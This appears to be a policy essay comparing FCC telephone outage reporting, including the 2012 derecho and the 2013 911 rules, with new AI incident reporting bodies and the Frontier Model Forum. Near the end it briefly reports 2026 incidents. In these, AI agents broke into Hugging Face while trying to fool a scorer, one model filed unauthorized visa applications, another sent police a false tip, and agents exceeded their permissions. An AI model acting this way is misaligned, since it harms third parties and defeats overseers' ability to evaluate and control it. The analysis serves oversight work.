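On the day of an outage, FCC staff use the company's notification to find out who has lost service and whether 911 still works. Months later they may use the final report, along with hundreds of others, to find a weakness that several companies share. They did both after a windstorm crossed the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic states on June 29, 2012. The FCC's *Impact of the June 2012 Derecho on Communications Networks and Services* (2013) reports that the agency first learned of the damage to telephone networks when companies began filing outage reports, and that it received 35 that day. The next afternoon it activated a limited version of DIRS for the worst-hit areas. Less than 18 months later, it adopted new rules for 911 networks.

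### Follow-up and best practices

A division of the FCC's public safety bureau analyzes the reports and, according to the Congressional Research Service, promotes practices that could prevent similar outages. Staff also contact companies informally about problems they notice in the reports.

Much of the follow-up goes through the Network Reliability Steering Committee, an industry group sponsored by the standards body ATIS. In its early years, the committee published weekly, quarterly and annual analyses of the outages reported to the FCC. It also passed individual reports to other companies almost as soon as they arrived. The Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team thought this was probably the committee's most useful service, because an engineer who read that a certain switch had failed could check the same model in their own network. Since the reports became confidential in 2004,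 FCC staff have shared their analyses with industry groups.

The committee and the FCC's advisory councils turn these lessons into best practices, such as running a 911 center's lines along separate routes. By 2013 the advisory councils had written several thousand, and one council had ranked them so companies would know where to start.

Best practices have two weaknesses as a way of preventing outages. First, companies don't have to follow them, and the FCC judges whether they do mainly from outage reports, so it tends to find out that a company ignored a practice after customers have lost service. Second, industry representatives help write the practices by consensus, and the FCC's *Improving 911 Reliability* (2013) acknowledges that the practices generally describe things companies say they already do.

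### From outage reports to the 911 rules

The FCC had noticed the problem behind the 2012 failures more than two years earlier. In March 2010, its staff publicly warned companies that, according to outage reports, a lack of backup routes had caused many 911 failures, and that companies could have fixed this "at little expense". The staff issued a similar warning on June 6, 2012, and the storm, a derecho, arrived 23 days later.

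Between the two warnings, the FCC asked companies whether their networks could survive a disaster. Verizon answered that its networks had "significant redundancy", and several companies urged the agency to keep relying on voluntary best practices.

The derecho disrupted 77 emergency call centers serving more than 3.6 million people. Seventeen lost service completely, which left more than two million people unable to reach 911. In Fairfax County, Virginia, the failure lasted seven hours and blocked nearly 1,900 calls.

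Companies filed 534 reports on outages that began between June 29 and July 6, and 45 of them involved 911. FCC staff used the reports to see where service had failed and to get the companies' first explanations. The staff then interviewed eight communications companies, 28 call centers, three battery makers and a generator maker, and sent out six further requests for data.

Even then, the FCC had one important fact wrong. Verizon had said that the backup generators at its Arlington, Virginia, office worked properly in a test a few days before the storm. The state's utility regulator checked the maintenance logs and found that a generator had failed to start in that test. The FCC learned this when the state published its findings in September. A Verizon spokesman said the earlier statement reflected what the company knew at the time. An AI regulator that accepts a developer's account without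 checking the logs could easily make the same mistake.

In January 2013 FCC staff concluded that companies could have avoided most of the 911 failures by following existing best practices. Backup power had failed in important offices, some 911 lines had no separate backup route, and companies couldn't monitor their own networks because some monitoring links had gone down. The FCC proposed rules in March and adopted them on December 12, 2013.

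The rules require companies that run 911 networks to take reasonable measures to keep them reliable, and to certify every year what they have done in three areas:

- checking that critical 911 lines follow separate routes
- maintaining backup power in central offices
- keeping network monitoring working when part of the network fails

A company can follow the best practices written into the rules, or describe another measure and explain why it is sufficient. The FCC can require repairs if it disagrees. The same order set specific requirements for notifying call centers of outages.

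Companies argued that they had already fixed the problems and that competition gave them enough reason to keep 911 reliable. CenturyLink pointed out that most carriers' networks had performed well in an extraordinary storm. Two of the five commissioners voted against the order. But competition is a weak incentive for 911 providers, because a county usually can't switch to another one. Companies had also had a fair chance to improve voluntarily, with two public warnings in a little over two years.

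A regulator can learn from good data what to fix long before it has the evidence, or the political support, to make companies fix it. The outage data showed the missing backup routes by March 2010, but the rule came more than three and a half years later, after a disaster. Earlier, in 2007, the FCC had adopted rules on backup power in response to Hurricane Katrina, but wireless companies challenged them in court and they never took effect.

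### What the telephone data have shown

In *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997), NIST computer scientist Kuhn used the FCC's early public reports, from April 1992 to March 1994, to sort 303 outages by cause. Kuhn measured each outage in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the outage's length. The FCC later adopted a similar measure, user-minutes.

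| Cause | Outages | Share of outages | Share of customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by telephone company staff | 77 | 25% | 14% |
| Errors by other people, mostly cut cables | 73 | 24% | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 19% | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 14% | 2% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 11% | 18% |
| Overloads | 18 | 6% | 44% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% | 1% |

Software caused more than twice as many outages as overloads, but only about a twentieth as many customer-minutes. The average software failure lasted two hours, and the average overload lasted almost 19 hours. Kuhn attributes the short software failures partly to recovery programs, which made up about half of the switches' code, and partly to staff who watched the network around the clock and could often solve a problem by restarting a switch.

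Based on the two columns, someone who wanted fewer outages would start with maintenance errors and careless digging, while someone who wanted to reduce lost service would start with capacity and natural disasters. Two disasters caused four times as many customer-minutes of lost service as all 44 software failures.

The figure for overloads is probably too high, because the reports counted everyone the equipment served, even though calls in progress continue during an overload. Excluding overloads, the two kinds of human error together account for half of the remaining customer-minutes, and software still accounts for less than 4 percent. This fits the conclusion of Enriquez, Brown and Patterson, in *A Study of FCC disruption reports*, that human error was the most significant cause of lost telephone service.

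European data show a similar gap between the number of failures and their effects. The EU agency ENISA reports each year on the most significant telecom incidents, based on summaries from national regulators. The latest report, *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), covers 188 incidents and 1,743 million lost user hours.

| Cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost (millions) | Share of user hours |
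|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 | 31% |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 | 23% |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 | 35% |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 | 11% |

On average, an incident with a natural cause led to about five times as many lost user hours as a system failure. Floods caused the largest losses, at almost 40 million user hours each.

ENISA's reporting form has categories for near misses and for the loss of a backup system, but regulators reported only one near miss and two backup failures for 2024. Including a category for near misses evidently isn't enough to get many of them reported.

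### Whether reporting reduces outages

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of incidents reported to ENISA rose from 156 to 188, while lost user hours fell by more than half, from 3,906 million to 1,743 million. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that European networks may be becoming more resilient, but the improvement seems to come mostly from one kind of failure having caused exceptionally large losses in 2023. Hours lost to faulty software changes and updates fell from 2,731 million to 524 million, slightly more than the total fell. Without those hours, the total would have risen a little, from about 1,175 million to 1,219 million, though this subtraction is only approximate because an incident can have several causes.

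Annual totals also vary too much for a single good year to show improvement. They rose from 841 million hours in 2020 to 5,106 million in 2021, according to Simoco's *An insight from the ENISA Telecom Security Incident report* (2024). Networks can't have become six times less reliable in a year. The totals are hard to compare partly because the rules keep changing. Around that time, regulators began to include online services such as WhatsApp, which may explain the unusually high number of incidents in 2021 and 2022.

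Lowering a threshold can make a network look less reliable than it was. Suppose a country has 40 outages a year that affect more than 100,000 people and 60 smaller ones that affect at least 50,000. If the regulator lowers the threshold from 100,000 to 50,000, the count rises from 40 to 100 and the average reported outage becomes smaller, although the network is as reliable as before. ENISA's *Annual Report Telecom Security Incidents 2017* (2018) gave lower thresholds as a possible reason why the average reported incident was shrinking.

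The American figures from before and after 1992 are also hard to compare, because they use different thresholds. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, asked the largest telephone companies about outages in 1990 and 1991. They listed more than 1,000 that affected at least 10,000 customers and lasted at least 15 minutes. Kuhn's two years of data contain 303 outages, but companies had to report an outage to the FCC only if it affected at least 30,000 customers and lasted at least 30 minutes. The difference therefore doesn't show that reporting cut outages by 70 percent. A fair comparison would apply one threshold to the individual records from both periods.

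Over 30 years, companies also replaced much of the equipment that failed in the early 1990s, and they would have done so without any reporting rule. The reports have been confidential since 2004, which makes it very hard for outsiders to separate the effect of reporting from the effects of other changes, or to check the FCC's estimate of how many fewer 911 calls were lost after 2008.

In 2011 the FCC asked the steering committee to study the timing fault that had shut down working 911 lines during heavy call traffic, as in the Maryland snowstorm that January. The committee published its recommendations in August. When the derecho struck ten months later, two companies that had followed only some or none of the recommendations had trouble with these lines at three call centers in three states, while companies that had followed all of them did better.

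All these companies faced the same storm under the same reporting rules, so changes in thresholds or technology can't explain the difference. But there were only a few companies, and one that follows every recommendation is probably more careful in other ways too. The comparison is also better evidence for sharing lessons than for mandatory reports, because the company involved in the Maryland failure never reported it. Outage reporting probably prevents some failures when companies act on what it reveals, but these figures don't show how many.

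The FCC holds the individual reports, so it could settle more of this than anyone else. It could apply today's thresholds to old outages and publish the trend for each major cause without naming companies.

### Who receives AI incident reports

The FCC has specialist staff, an industry committee and three decades of reports. The bodies that receive AI incident reports are just starting.

In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. Large developers also use the portal to submit regular summaries of the risks from their internal models. After receiving reports, the office's main duty is to produce an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed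 nothing on AI incidents in August 2026, before the first summary was due.

An emergency office knows how to coordinate a response, but explaining why an AI agent deceived its developer takes different skills. The FCC can also amend its own rules, whereas California's legislature would have to change the law if incident reports showed that SB 53 covered the wrong events. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the state's Department of Technology may advise lawmakers on which developers the law should cover.

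New York's arrangement is closer to the FCC's because the department that houses the state's new AI office can write rules as well as collect reports. The office will have no mandatory reports to analyze until the law takes effect in January 2027.

In the EU, the AI Office handles reports about general-purpose models, and national authorities handle those about high-risk systems. The European Commission has published a reporting template for each. The AI Office found OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach inadequate and questioned it. For high-risk systems, the EU could eventually produce combined figures much as ENISA does for telephones, since national authorities already have to notify the Commission.

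Most other countries are further behind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in how countries review incidents and learn from them.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the telecom committee

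AI developers have their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and dangerous capabilities. A member might warn the others about a new way to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Members may use what they learn for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving tests or fixing their own systems.

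This is in some ways better than the telecom arrangement, because the people who receive the information build the defenses. Members can also share a weakness before it causes an incident, whereas the telecom committee mostly learned about failures afterward.

But the committee had a steady supply of reports that companies were legally required to file, and it published its analyses, whereas the Forum depends on what members choose to share. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no figures for warnings, fixes or prevented incidents. Outsiders therefore have even less evidence to judge by than they do with the FCC's estimate for 911 calls.

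The 2026 incidents also raise doubts about how much gets reported through the channel. It had existed for more than a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet other developers found similar incidents of their own only after the public disclosure. Forum members can't share incidents they haven't noticed, so the problem may be poor monitoring more than poor sharing.

The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels like its own and keep mandatory reports for clearly defined, more serious events. It argues that broad definitions would make important reports harder to find, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but the second argument is still good. A regulator could address it by making the duty depend only on the event, so a developer would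 gain nothing by withholding information from the Forum.

The Forum also warns that an agency that can receive reports can't necessarily act on them, and it recommends building the capacity to act alongside the reporting duty. The FCC's experience before the derecho supports this. Its staff had received the reports and understood the pattern, but they could do little more than remind companies.

### Statistics and case studies

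Outage statistics are useful to regulators because telephone failures are numerous and fairly similar. Suppose a quarter of 3,000 outages have the same cause. If those outages are typical, the true share is almost certainly between 23 and 27 percent, which is precise enough for a regulator to plan around. If 3 of 12 AI incidents have the same cause, the share is also a quarter, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent.

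Small numbers also make trends unreliable. If a country averages ten serious AI incidents a year and nothing changes, chance alone will produce seven or fewer in about one year out of five. Officials might credit a new law for a 30 percent drop that happened by chance. If the average were 1,000 similar, unrelated incidents, a drop that large would be practically impossible by chance.

The incidents also have to be alike. In 2026 one group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, one model filed visa applications on a government website, and another sent the police a false tip about a homicide. All three could be classed as "unauthorized action by an AI model", but a company would learn very little from that total about how to prevent the next one. There is no agreed set of narrower categories yet. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes,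 but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

A detailed case study can be useful even when the incident is the only one of its kind. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach found that the agents were trying to fool a scorer they wrongly believed was reading their transcripts. Any developer can check whether its own agents have similar beliefs about how it tests them. One case can't show how common the problem is, and a striking one may draw attention away from duller failures that do more harm.

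Telephone regulators needed both outage statistics and studies of single events. By 2010 the statistics had shown that missing backup routes caused many 911 failures. A study of one storm then showed how missing backup routes, dead generators and failed monitoring systems combined to cut off two million people from 911, and it gave the FCC the evidence for a rule.

AI regulators will probably have to work in the opposite order for serious incidents. A dozen careful case studies could show which causes recur and which details matter, and regulators could then use those findings to choose the categories on their forms. Common, minor events, such as agents trying to exceed their permissions, are already numerous enough to count if developers define them the same way.
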